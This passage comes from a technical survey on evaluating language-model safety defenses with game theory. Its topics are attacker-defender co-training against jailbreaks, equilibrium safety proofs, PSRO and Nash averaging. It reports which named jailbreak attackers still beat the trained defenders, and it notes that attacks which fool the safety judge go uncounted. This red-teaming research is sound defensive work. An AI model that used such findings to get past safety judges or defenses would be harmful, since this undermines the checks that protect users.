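| X-Teaming (several turns) | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

Both methods helped on every test, including those with outside attackers. But MAGIC cut successful attacks by more than 90% on WildGuardTest and by only about a quarter against AutoDAN-Turbo. Part of MAGIC's advantage on the fixed prompts may come from the judge, because Wen and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3Guard, to reward the defender in training and to score those tests. GPT-4o judged the PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo results.

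Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests with outside attackers. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming's only from 76% to 66%. These attackers refine their prompts as they go, but none was trained at length against the finished defender, as the new Go attackers were, so the true worst-case success rate is probably higher.

Co-training did prevent one kind of collapse, in which the attacker relies on a single tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. When both sides learned, no tactic made up more than 30%. As the defender learns to block the attacker's most common tactic, training rewards the attacker for finding others.

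The defender can also collapse by refusing almost everything. Models trained with Self-RedTeam normally write private reasoning before they answer. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, one version of Llama 3.1 answered only 53% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 94% when it could reason first.

There is less evidence about cycling. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker succeeded less often as training went on, but this result compares each attacker only with the defender at the same point in training, the same kind of comparison that misled the developer in the D1 and D2 example. Wen and colleagues made a cross-generation table from 320 harmful requests. They report that the attacker improved at first, the defender quickly adapted, and the results then leveled off.

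Wen and colleagues interpret the leveling off as a sign of equilibrium. It could also mean that the attacker had stopped finding new attacks, as three of the Go attackers did. The tests with outside attackers favor the second explanation. According to Wen and colleagues' theorem, a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, yet AutoDAN-Turbo still got harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

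It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from letting the attacker adapt. Self-RedTeam did better with an adapting attacker than with a fixed set of attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 37% of the time instead of 51%. MAGIC found the opposite on the same benchmark, where attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained with a frozen attacker and 19.8% against one trained with an adapting attacker. However, the defender trained with the adapting attacker was more useful, answering 94.5% of the harmless requests in another test instead of 81.2%.

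Liu and colleagues' baseline used a fixed stock of old prompts, but MAGIC's frozen attacker still wrote a new attack for each request. A skilled attacker may therefore provide much of the benefit even if it stops learning. Both comparisons also rely on WildJailbreak, a fixed test.

### What the equilibrium guarantees assume

Both projects include a theorem that a defender at equilibrium is safe against every prompt. Liu and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If some prompt got an unsafe answer, which scores −1, the attacker could use that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing strategy, which is impossible at equilibrium.

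This argument works if the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a prompt gets an unsafe answer, worth −1, 10% of the time and an answer worth 1 otherwise. The defender averages 0.8 on that prompt, so an attacker with better options would not use it, and the equilibrium could still include the unsafe answers. Wen and colleagues make a related objection, that the theorem guarantees safety only on average.

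Their own theorem avoids the problem by using a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never uses. If a refusal always scores at least 0, a best answer can't score below 0, so it is safe by their definition. The proof is correct, but it doesn't use the attacker. It assumes a defender that never makes a mistake, and the main difficulty is producing one.

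Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues state. They also explain that their guarantee covers only attackers who follow the rules of the game, such as keeping the intent of the original request when they rewrite it. "Safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe, so an attack that fools the judge does not count as a failure.

Both proofs also require refusal to be a safe choice for every prompt, which the training rewards do not automatically ensure. A defender that refuses a harmless request gains points for a safe answer and loses points for an unnecessary refusal, so its total is at least 0 only if the penalty is no larger than the gain.

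The assumption can fail in a more basic way for agents. A chatbot usually does no harm by declining to answer, but an attacker may want an agent to refuse. For example, if an agent is supposed to warn its user about a deadline, an attacker who wants to prevent the warning succeeds by making the agent refuse.

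## Empirical game-theoretic analysis

A developer can also treat a cross-generation table as a game, calculate which mixture of defenders is hardest to beat, and then look for an attack that beats it. Researchers call this method empirical game-theoretic analysis because the payoffs come from running the players rather than from a written description of the game. Wellman and colleagues trace the first explicit argument for it to a 2002 paper on pricing and bidding.

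The method has seven steps:

1. Choose a strategy pool, which is a finite set of attacks and defenses.
2. Run every attack against every defense, many times if the results vary.
3. Average the results to estimate each payoff.
4. Calculate an equilibrium of the resulting table, which is the empirical game.
5. Search outside the pool for an attack that does better against the defender's equilibrium mixture, and for a defense that does better against the attacker's.
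6. Add whatever the search finds to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2, running only the new pairs.

### A third attack and a third defense

In the earlier example with two defenses and two attacks, the defender uses D1 3/8 of the time and D2 otherwise, and both attacks succeed 35% of the time. Suppose a search now finds a third attack, A3:

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 | Attack A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense D1 | 10% | 60% | 50% |
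| Defense D2 | 50% | 20% | 40% |

Against the old mixture, A3 succeeds 3/8 × 50% + 5/8 × 40% = 43.75% of the time. The attacker's regret is therefore 8.75 points. A tester who attacked each defense separately could easily have overlooked A3, because A2 works better against D1 and A1 works better against D2. A3 does well against the mixture because it works fairly well against both defenses.

The developer then solves the larger table. If the defender uses D1 with probability *p*, A1 succeeds at a rate of 50 − 40*p*, A2 at 20 + 40*p* and A3 at 40 + 10*p*. The defender minimizes the highest of these rates by setting *p* = 1/5, where A1 and A3 both succeed 42% of the time. A2 succeeds only 28% of the time, so it drops out of the attacker's mixture, which is now 1/5 A1 and 4/5 A3. The value of the game rises by 7 points, less than the 8.75 points of regret, because the defender has also adjusted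 its mixture.

Next, the developer patches D1 against A3 to produce D3. A1 and A2 still succeed 10% and 60% of the time against D3, but A3 succeeds only 20% of the time. The attacker's current mixture succeeds 18% of the time against D3, instead of 42%, so the developer adds D3 to the pool. The defender can now use D3 three-eighths of the time and D2 otherwise, which brings the value back to 35%. The attacker returns to using A1 and A2 half the time each.

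A2's return is a reason to keep old strategies in the pool after they drop out of the equilibrium. If the developer had deleted A2 in the previous round, D3 alone would have looked like the best choice, with a value of 20%. A2 would then have beaten it 60% of the time.

### Double oracle and PSRO

In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm, which automates this loop. An oracle is any procedure that finds a best response. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes how the algorithm solves the game for the current pool, finds each player's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, and adds any response that the pool doesn't already contain.

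Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend the idea to games too large for exact best responses by using reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response for each player. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) defines two terms used in PSRO papers. The restricted game is the game among the strategies in the pool, and a meta-strategy is a mixed strategy over the pool.

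PSRO differs from an ordinary arms race mainly in the opponent each new player trains against. The attacker trains against the defender's equilibrium mixture instead of the defender's latest version. Neither A1 nor A2 gains anything against that mixture, so the attacker has to find a new attack.

Finding a good response is often difficult. *CyGym* (2025) describes a network game in which a player can act on any subset of the devices at each step. Twenty devices have more than a million subsets, too many for ordinary reinforcement learning to compare one by one. Lanier and Vorobeychik train a filter to pick a few promising devices and search only among those. The number of devices the filter picks grows with the logarithm of the network's size. The method ran on a network of 20,000 devices, where standard alternatives ran out of memory or became slower by orders of magnitude.

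A filter can also hide the best attack. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if a player loses at most *ε* at each step by using the filtered choice, it loses at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*) in total, where *γ* is the weight on the next step's payoff relative to the current one. With *γ* = 0.99, the total loss could be 100*ε*. The proof assumes that the player knows the true long-run value of every action it considers, but a trained program only estimates these values.

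### When the loop can stop

With exact best responses, the loop can stop when neither player has one that improves on its equilibrium mixture. Until then, the searches put limits on the value of the full game. The success rate of the best attack on the defender's mixture is an upper limit, because the defender can always keep using that mixture. The success rate of the attacker's mixture against the best defense is a lower limit, for the same reason. If the three attacks and three defenses are the only ones that exist, the example goes as follows:

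| Round | Value within the pool | Best attack on the defender's mixture | Best defense against the attacker's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 43.75% (A3) | 35% |
| 2 | 42% | 42% | 18% (D3) |
| 3 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

After the third round the two limits meet, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm always reaches an equilibrium if the number of strategies is finite, because each round before the last adds at least one new strategy. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) states the same condition for games between attackers and defenders of computer systems. This guarantee has little practical use when the attacks are pieces of text, because there are far too many to search.

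When responses are trained, the procedure usually stops once neither side's new strategy improves on the current mixture. But training may have failed to find a better strategy that exists, a problem that also affects estimates of exploitability.

Stopping early is also risky because adding strategies can move the analysis further from equilibrium before bringing it closer. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies available to both players. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 always earn 1, 2 and 3 points, respectively. Strategy 4 earns 4, 6, 8 and 4 points against strategies 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. If an analyst adds the strategies in numerical order, a player's regret in the full game rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then drops to 0 when the analyst adds strategy 4. Double oracle would do better here because it would immediately add strategy 4, the best response to strategy 1.

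The method's main limitation is that an equilibrium holds only within the pool. Pool regret, which counts only switches to strategies in the pool, is zero at any exact equilibrium of the table, however poor the attacks are. Before A3 was found, pool regret was zero and the value was 35%, and the table contained no evidence that another attack would succeed 43.75% of the time. Adding strategies can raise the regret of a given pair of mixtures but never lower it.

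A large pool can therefore still be a poor one. Solving for an equilibrium among the nine related attackers in the Go arms race would not have revealed the outside attackers that beat the final defender.

### Errors in the payoffs

So far, the example has assumed that the developer knows every success rate exactly, but in practice each one is an average over a limited number of runs. Tuyls and colleagues proved that if every estimated payoff is within *t* of the truth, an equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2*t*-approximate equilibrium of the true one, meaning that neither player could gain more than 2*t* by switching strategies. The bound is 2*t* because a player's equilibrium strategy may be worth up to *t* less than estimated, and the best alternative up to *t* more.

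Suppose a tester underestimates A1's success rate by 5 points and overestimates A2's by 5 points, against both D1 and D2. In the estimated equilibrium, the defender then uses D1 with probability 1/4 instead of 3/8, and the estimated value is still 35%. A1 actually succeeds 40% of the time against that mixture, so the attacker's regret is 5 points, within the limit of 10.

The number of runs needed for such a guarantee can be large. For success rates, one formula that Wellman and colleagues report is:

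runs per pair = ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*t*²)

Here *N* is the number of payoffs in the table, and *δ* is the acceptable probability that at least one estimate is off by more than *t*. For the table with four payoffs, keeping every error within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 1,015 runs per pair. Keeping every error within 1 point takes about 25,000. For a table with 21 attacks and 21 defenses, keeping every error within 5 points takes about 1,960 runs per pair, or more than 860,000 in total.

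These guarantees are often pessimistic. Wellman and colleagues estimated a small auction game from 20 runs per combination of strategies. A similar formula guaranteed only that regret would be below about 11.3, but the true regret was 0.01. They also tried bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the recorded results, builds a new table from them, and recalculates the regret of the original equilibrium. Across 50 such tables, the average regret was 0.24, and 95% of the values were below 0.72. Bootstrapping gives a more realistic estimate of the sampling error here, but it cannot show what a missing strategy would have done.

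Too few runs can also produce equilibria that don't exist in the true game. In 100 random auction games, Wellman and colleagues found many false equilibria with 100 runs per combination, and the number fell steadily as they increased the runs to 1,000.

### Measuring only the payoffs that matter

In simulated attacks on networks, estimating payoffs is often the slowest part of PSRO. Solving the payoff table takes milliseconds, but the simulator has to run each new attacker against every defender in the pool, and each new defender against every attacker. Lanier and colleagues shorten this step by working out which payoffs can affect the result.

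The 2*t* bound depends on the largest error anywhere in the table. Lanier and colleagues replace it with an average that weights each error by how often the opponent uses that strategy in the estimated equilibrium. If the equilibrium of the estimated table is exact, the defender's regret in the true game is at most:

2 × (maximum over defenses *d* of the sum over attacks *a* of *q*(*a*) × |error(*d*, *a*)|)

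*q*(*a*) is the probability that the attacker uses attack *a*. If the attacker never uses A2, an error in A2's estimated success rate cannot affect the defender's regret, but it can affect the attacker's regret because A2 may be better than the tester thinks.

A payoff is irrelevant to both players only if the equilibrium uses neither its attack nor its defense. In the final round of the example, the equilibrium uses D2, D3, A1 and A2, so the only irrelevant payoff is A3 against D1. For a pool of *n_D* defenses and *n_A* attacks, of which the equilibrium uses *s_D* and *s_A*, the number of payoffs that matter is:

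*n_D* *s_A* + *n_A* *s_D* − *s_D* *s_A*

The first term counts the pairs that match any defense with an attack in use, the second counts the pairs that match any attack with a defense in use, and the third subtracts the pairs counted twice. Lanier and colleagues apply the formula to two games with 21 strategies per player, and therefore 441 payoffs each. In the first game, each player's equilibrium mixture uses two strategies, so only 80 payoffs matter. In the second, a version of Blotto, the game of dividing troops among battlefields, each player's mixture uses 12 strategies, so 360 payoffs matter.

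Nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, so the method has to estimate along the way which payoffs matter. It trains a model on all the payoffs measured so far and uses the model to predict the rest. It then measures the payoffs that have both a large weight in the estimated equilibrium and an uncertain prediction. It also measures a few payoffs at random, because the model's confident predictions may be wrong.

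Lanier and colleagues ran 12 rounds of PSRO, and in each round the cheaper methods could measure only 5% of the table. The last two columns show the average exploitability afterwards, as a fraction of the payoff range:

| How the method fills in the table | Simulator runs | Game where 80 payoffs matter | Blotto, where 360 matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier and colleagues' method | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
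| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random selection | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Measuring every payoff | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Minimum-regret-first search, an older method, takes the pair of strategies with the lowest known regret and tests another strategy that one of the players could switch to. In the first game, the new method did about as well as measuring every payoff, with a third of the effort (the difference between 0.024 and 0.036 may be due to chance). In Blotto, measuring every payoff was clearly better. The formula partly predicts this, since a tester who expects 82% of the payoffs to matter has little to gain from skipping any.

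The method was also tested on the simulated network of language-model agents described at the start, with seven attackers and seven defenders. The simulator had already measured 36 of the 49 payoffs. The method had to measure one more to reach the lowest exploitability any method achieved, while a version that chose payoffs at random needed four. In CyGym's simulator, the choice of which payoffs to measure made little difference, and most of the benefit came from predicting the missing ones.

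Both network tests measured exploitability within a fixed pool of strategies. They show how little effort a tester needs to solve a given payoff table, but not how well the defenders would resist a new prompt injection.

Lanier and colleagues' tightest bound was on average a quarter of the standard one. Calculating these bounds requires the exact error in each estimate, although they write in their conclusion that an analyst can use the bounds without the true payoffs. An analyst who does not know the errors can use a separate certificate, which assumes the best possible result for a player who switches to an untested pairing. Suppose nobody had tested A3 against D1. With an assumed success rate of 100% for that pairing, A3 could succeed up to 3/8 × 100% + 5/8 × 40% = 62.5% of the time against the old mixture. The upper bound on the attacker's regret would then be 27.5 points, plus an allowance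 for sampling error, compared with a true regret of 8.75 points.

### Trained network defenders

In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) used double oracle to evaluate programs that defend simulated networks. Training a new response is slow, so they gave the learning programs extra rewards for intermediate progress. These rewards don't change which strategy is best, so an attacker has no incentive to collect them instead of doing damage.

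They also let each player use several response oracles, so different learning methods can propose new strategies in the same round. This partly addresses the lack of variety in a pool of similar attackers, since one method may find an attack that another misses. A tester can also compare ways of training defenders within one game.

Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, reports results from a similar system that the defense company BAE Systems developed. It deploys a weighted mixture of defenders, using the probabilities from the equilibrium. Exploitability here means how much the attacker gains by switching from its current tactics to the best response that its training can find:

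| Simulator | How the attacker learns | Exploitability before | Exploitability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | Deep reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

Like the negative estimates discussed earlier, the first result of −12.50 means only that the search found no attack better than the existing ones, although the poster describes it as a reduction of 132%, with the attacker unable to win. The PrimAITE result, a fall of 81%, is easier to interpret because the search still found a better attack. The two rows are not comparable because the simulators score games on different scales.

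### Conversations with scammers

*Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to phone scams. The defender is a language model that pretends to be a victim to waste a scammer's time, and another copy of the same model plays the scammer. Each side has ten tactics. For example, the scammer can create urgency or claim authority, and the defender can stall or ask questions.

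They simulated 100 conversations with each of three older models and labeled the tactics used in every turn. The payoff for a pair of tactics is the scammer's average score over all the turns in which the pair occurred. They then calculated an equilibrium for each model:

| Model playing both sides | Scammer's win rate | Average length | Value to the scammer per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 41% | 42 turns | 0 |
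| GPT-4 | 49% | 35 turns | 0.067 |
| Mixtral | 88% | 29 turns | 0.978 |

Basta and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek is the best defender of the three. However, each defender faced a different scammer, so Mixtral's poor result could mean that Mixtral is a weak defender, a strong scammer or both. Running every defender against every scammer would distinguish between these explanations.

The payoffs are also less reliable than those from a planned experiment, because the models chose which tactics to use. DeepSeek's defender used one of its tactics in about 0.1% of 4,200 turns. Those four or so turns can't cover all ten scammer tactics, so some pairs of tactics have no average payoff. In addition, the scammer's score in each turn includes the share of the card details it has obtained so far, so a tactic that scammers tend to use late in a call gets credit for what earlier tactics achieved.

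To measure learning, Basta and colleagues compared the frequency of each defender's tactics with the equilibrium probabilities. By one of their measures, DeepSeek's defender scored 0.973 out of 1. A defender that always used DeepSeek's favorite tactic would have scored 0.972, although a scammer could predict it perfectly. Regret would have been more informative, because it measures how much a scammer could gain from the defender's remaining difference from equilibrium.

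Basta and colleagues stopped at step 4 and did not search for an eleventh tactic. They acknowledge that real scammers might behave differently from simulated ones. They also treat the game as zero-sum, but note that a scammer with several targets at once would require a general-sum model.

### General-sum games and multiple equilibria

The loop also works for general-sum games, with a separate payoff table for each player. Lanier and colleagues' bounds apply to these games too.

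Adding an attack to the pool can make the defender's position look better in a general-sum game, but never in a zero-sum game. In the earlier case where every success is worth 1 to the attacker, the defender loses 1 when A1 succeeds and 4 when A2 succeeds, for an average loss of 0.56 per attempt at equilibrium. If A3 joins the pool and the defender loses 1 when it succeeds, the attacker stops using A2, the attack success rate rises from 35% to 42%, and the defender's average loss falls to 0.42.

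The lower loss holds if attackers care only about succeeding. An attacker who wants to do damage would still use A2, so a developer should also calculate the loss from each attack in the pool. Against the new mixture, A2 succeeds 28% of the time, and the defender loses an average of 1.12 per attempt.

A game can also have several equilibria. This is mostly harmless in a zero-sum game, because every equilibrium has the same value and the defender can choose any of its equilibrium strategies. In the final round of the example, the defender could use D1 instead of D3 up to 1/12 of the time and still concede only 35%.

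In general-sum games, different equilibria can have different payoffs, and a strategy from one may do badly against a strategy from another. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Going to Bach together is an equilibrium, and so is going to Stravinsky together, but if each person follows a different equilibrium, they end up apart and get nothing. When a game has several equilibria, a strategy has a separate regret score for each, which complicates methods such as Nash averaging that rate individual players from the finished table.

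One way to handle several equilibria is to ask a question that doesn't require choosing among them. Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013), in *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, studied whether computer owners would voluntarily follow a security protocol that lets computers form new connections only through introductions from existing contacts. In each round, they searched for a profitable way to break the rules in the equilibrium with the most rule-following, and for a profitable way to follow them in the equilibrium with the least.

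The procedure can end when neither search finds an improvement on any remaining equilibrium, though the three researchers say time usually runs out first. They found that compliance was incomplete but substantial enough for the protocol to meet its security goals in the simulated scenarios. The incentive to comply was strongest for the computers that attackers targeted.

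## Nash averaging

An equilibrium is a mixture of strategies, but people who compare defenses usually want a score for each one. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, gets these scores from the equilibrium. It treats a table of results as a game, finds the equilibrium mixture of opponents, and rates each player by its average result against that mixture. A plain average instead gives every opponent the same weight, so it depends on how many opponents of each kind the tester included.

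### How the rating works

One version of the method is for agents that play each other, as in Go:

1. Convert each win rate into log-odds, using natural logarithms, and call the log-odds of agent *i* beating agent *j* *A*(*i*, *j*).
2. Imagine two players who each pick a team, meaning a set of probabilities over the agents. Each player draws one agent from its team. The first player's payoff is the log-odds of its agent winning, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that.
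3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game with the highest entropy, and call its probabilities *p**.
4. Rate each agent by its expected log-odds against the equilibrium team:

rating of *i* = sum over agents *j* of *A*(*i*, *j*) × *p**(*j*)

The value of this game is zero, because either player could break even by copying the other's team. No agent can have a positive rating, since a player could then gain by switching to it. Every agent on the equilibrium team has a rating of zero.

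Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures how evenly a mixture spreads its weight. The rule uses entropy to choose among equilibria, since a game can have several. In a zero-sum game, any blend of two equilibrium mixtures is also an equilibrium mixture, and entropy has a single maximum on such a set, so the rule always picks one mixture.

An agent can have positive average log-odds and still lose most of its games. For example, an agent that wins 99% of the time against a third of its opponents and 10% of the time against the rest has slightly positive average log-odds, but it wins only about 40% of its games. A win rate of 100% also has infinite log-odds, so a tester has to cap the value.

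### Rating defenses against attacks

Applying Nash averaging to an attack table requires the version that Balduzzi and colleagues designed for agents and tasks, in which each player picks a mixture of agents and a mixture of tasks. The payoffs then separate into two copies of the ordinary game between a defender and an attacker, so the equilibrium mixtures are the same ones a developer would get by solving that game directly. A defense's Nash average is the success rate of the equilibrium mixture of attacks against it, and an attack's Nash average is its success rate against the equilibrium mixture of defenses.

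In the earlier example with three defenses and three attacks, the equilibrium attacker uses A1 and A2 half the time each and never uses A3:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | Plain average | Nash average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 35% | 60% |
| D2 | 50% | 20% | 40% | 36.7% | 35% | 50% |
| D3 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 60% |

The plain average makes D3 look best because two of the three attacks do badly against it. Nash averaging rates all three defenses equally.

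The tied ratings don't reflect two differences between the defenses. D3 is never worse than D1 and is much better against A3, but A3 has no weight, so it doesn't affect the ratings. The defenses also have different worst cases. An attacker who knew it faced D3 would always use A2 and succeed 60% of the time, not 35%. The equilibrium attacks are the hardest mixture for the pool of defenses as a whole, but another strategy may be much harder for a particular defense. A defense's Nash average minus the value of the game is therefore only a lower bound on its exploitability.

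The table also shows why the choice of equilibrium matters. In equilibrium, the defender can use D1 in place of D3 up to 1/12 of the time. A3's rating is 32.5% if D1's share is zero and 35% if it is 1/12, which is the share the entropy rule gives.

### Adding copies

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a rating that stays the same when a tester adds a copy of an agent or task. This property is called clone invariance. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, which gives log-odds of 4.6. All three agents have a plain average of zero. Now add a second copy of C:

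| | A | B | C1 | C2 | Plain average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 0 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 0 |
| C1 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now has the best plain average only because it beats C, and there are two copies of C. Elo ratings shift in the same direction. The equilibrium team changes from a third each of A, B and C to a third each of A and B and a sixth of each copy of C, so the Nash averages stay at zero.

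Adding a copy of an attack changes a defense's plain average but not its Nash average. A1 and A2 succeed 35% of the time on average against both D1 and D2. If the tester adds a second copy of A1, the plain averages become 26.7% for D1 and 40% for D2, while both Nash averages stay at 35%. This is a practical advantage of Nash averaging, because injection benchmarks often contain many rewordings of a few basic attacks.

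Rewordings are seldom exact copies, but the method can often cope with close ones. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents and three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 |
| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 |
| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 |

Plain averages over the first three tasks rank the agents A, B, C. Including the variant reverses the order. The equilibrium gives the variant no weight, so the Nash averages are 85.06 for A and C and 85 for B whether or not the variant is included.

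### The theorem

Balduzzi and colleagues prove three properties of the version for agents that play each other, and similar ones for agents and tasks.

Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings. If a team is an equilibrium of the original table, it remains an equilibrium of the enlarged table however the agent's weight is split among its copies, because opponents do equally well against each copy. Merging the copies back into one agent gives an equilibrium of the original table. The entropy rule splits the weight evenly among the copies.

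This argument is complete when the original table has only one equilibrium, but it has a gap when there are several. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, A beats C with log-odds of 1, and B beats C with log-odds of 2. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. The entropy rule gives each a weight of one half, so C's rating is −1.5. If the tester adds a copy of B, the rule gives A, B and the copy one third each, which slightly lowers C's rating, to −1.67.

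The continuity result bounds the effect of errors in the table. If every estimated log-odds value is within *ε* of the true value, no opponent can beat the estimated equilibrium team by more than *ε* in the true game. When agents are evaluated against tasks, the limit is 2*ε*, the same as the general bound for empirical games.

The last property describes two extreme cases. In a purely cyclic table, every agent's average log-odds are zero. The equilibrium team then contains all the agents in equal shares, because no agent can gain against that team and no other team has higher entropy. In a purely transitive table, differences in ratings explain every result, so a player's payoff is its team's average rating minus the opposing team's. Both players therefore choose the agent with the highest rating, or an even mixture of the top agents if several tie.

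The invariance result holds only in zero-sum games. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a general-sum example, the game of Chicken, in which copying one move makes the entropy rule select a completely different equilibrium. A developer therefore cannot rely on the invariance result when their losses differ from the attacker's gains.

### A jump at one half

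The continuity result limits how badly the equilibrium team can do, but the team itself can change abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues show this by adding a transitive pattern of size *e* to a cycle among three agents:

| Pairing | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| A against B | 1 + *e* |
| B against C | 1 + *e* |
| C against A | 1 − 2*e* |

When *e* is at most 1/2, A and C each have weight (1 + *e*)/3, B has weight (1 − 2*e*)/3, and all three ratings are zero. At *e* = 1/2, B's weight reaches zero, and A and C have half each. Above 1/2, A beats both B and C and has all the weight. C's rating is then slightly below zero, but B's drops at once from 0 to −1.5.

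A and C are evenly matched at the point of the jump, so the ratings depend on which of them happens to win more games. Suppose A's true win rate against C is 52%. In a 100-game match, C would still win more games than A about 31% of the time, and the tester would report a three-way tie. In most other matches, the tester would report A as the sole winner, with B far behind. With 2,400 games, the chance of the wrong result falls to about 2%. If A and C are exactly even, playing more games will not make the ratings stable.

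Defenses can have the same problem. Suppose that A1 succeeds 10% of the time against D1 and 50% against D2, while A2 succeeds 60% of the time against D1. The ratings depend on A2's success rate against D2:

| A2 against D2 | Share of A2 in the attack mixture | Nash average of D1 | Nash average of D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 78% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 51% | 100% | 60% | 51% |

A change of two points in one entry, which could easily be sampling error, turns a tie into a gap of nine points.

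This instability matters less to a developer who wants to deploy the equilibrium mixture than to one who wants to publish ratings. A developer who wrongly concludes that A beats C and deploys A alone loses only C's small advantage over A, but the same mistake could make B's published rating wrong by 1.5.

Noise also makes copies harder to recognize. If a tester includes 20 copies of A1 and tries each one 100 times against D2, the luckiest copy will typically appear to succeed about 59% of the time, even if every copy really succeeds half the time. The equilibrium attacker will favor the lucky copies, so the table will make attacks look more effective than they are.

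Smoothing the equilibrium can remove the jump. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the game that makes the equilibrium unique and limits how fast it can change as the payoffs change. But smoothing may also remove invariance, since Balduzzi and colleagues note that the smoothed equilibrium they considered changes when a tester adds copies.

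### The Atari re-analysis

Balduzzi and colleagues tried their method on 54 Atari games, then a standard benchmark for programs that learn by trial and error. They collected published scores for 20 agents, including human players and a program that acted at random, and rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1.

Humans were among five agents that tied for first with a Nash average of 0.354. Nash averaging gave weight to only five games: Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye, Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans on Atari, and that they had appeared to do so under plain averages because the benchmark contained too many games that suited them.

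The tie is weak evidence for this conclusion, because agents with positive weight always tie. The humans received positive weight because they did well on a few games that the programs of the time played poorly.

Newer programs have changed the result. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 20 agents, including later programs such as MuZero and Agent57. Under a related rating method that compares agents with each other on each game, three programs tied for first and humans ranked seventh, compared with 18th by plain average.

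### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had the same idea decades earlier. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 into what theorists now call maximal lotteries. When voters rank several alternatives, the margin for each pair is the number of voters who prefer the first alternative minus the number who prefer the second. These margins are the payoffs of a zero-sum game, and a maximal lottery is an equilibrium mixture. If an alternative drawn from the lottery is compared with any given rival, on average at least as many voters prefer the drawn alternative as prefer the rival.

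Marris and colleagues describe Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries that extends them from vote margins to any zero-sum payoffs.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, give a strong argument for the method. They consider two requirements:

- If two groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group should accept it too.
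- Adding variants of one alternative should not change the probabilities of the others, and the variants should share their probability as they would in a vote among themselves.

They prove that no deterministic voting rule meets both requirements and that, under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only randomized rule that does. The original proof described voters as fractions of a population. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to elections with a finite number of voters. When that number is odd and every voter ranks all the alternatives without ties, there is exactly one maximal lottery, so no entropy rule is needed.

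Lanctot and colleagues apply voting methods to AI by treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. This is a problem if the tasks are attacks, because the method counts the attacks on which a defense does better, while an attacker needs only one attack that works. In the table of three defenses, D3 ranks above D2 under A1 and A3 but below it under A2, so D3 wins by two votes to one. D3 also beats D1, because it ranks higher under A3 and the two tie under A1 and A2. The maximal lottery therefore puts all its weight on D3, although A2 succeeds against it 60% of the time.

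Each copy of an attack also counts as an extra voter. With two more copies of A2, D2 would win instead. Lanctot and colleagues see this as an advantage for ordinary benchmarks, because it lets users decide how much each task matters.

Maximal lotteries can also change abruptly when the mix of users changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to both rivals and model 2 to model 3, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. For each pair of models, 80% of each group shares the group's preference. When 49% of users are English speakers, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of almost half each, but at 51% it gives model 1 all of the probability.

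### Objections

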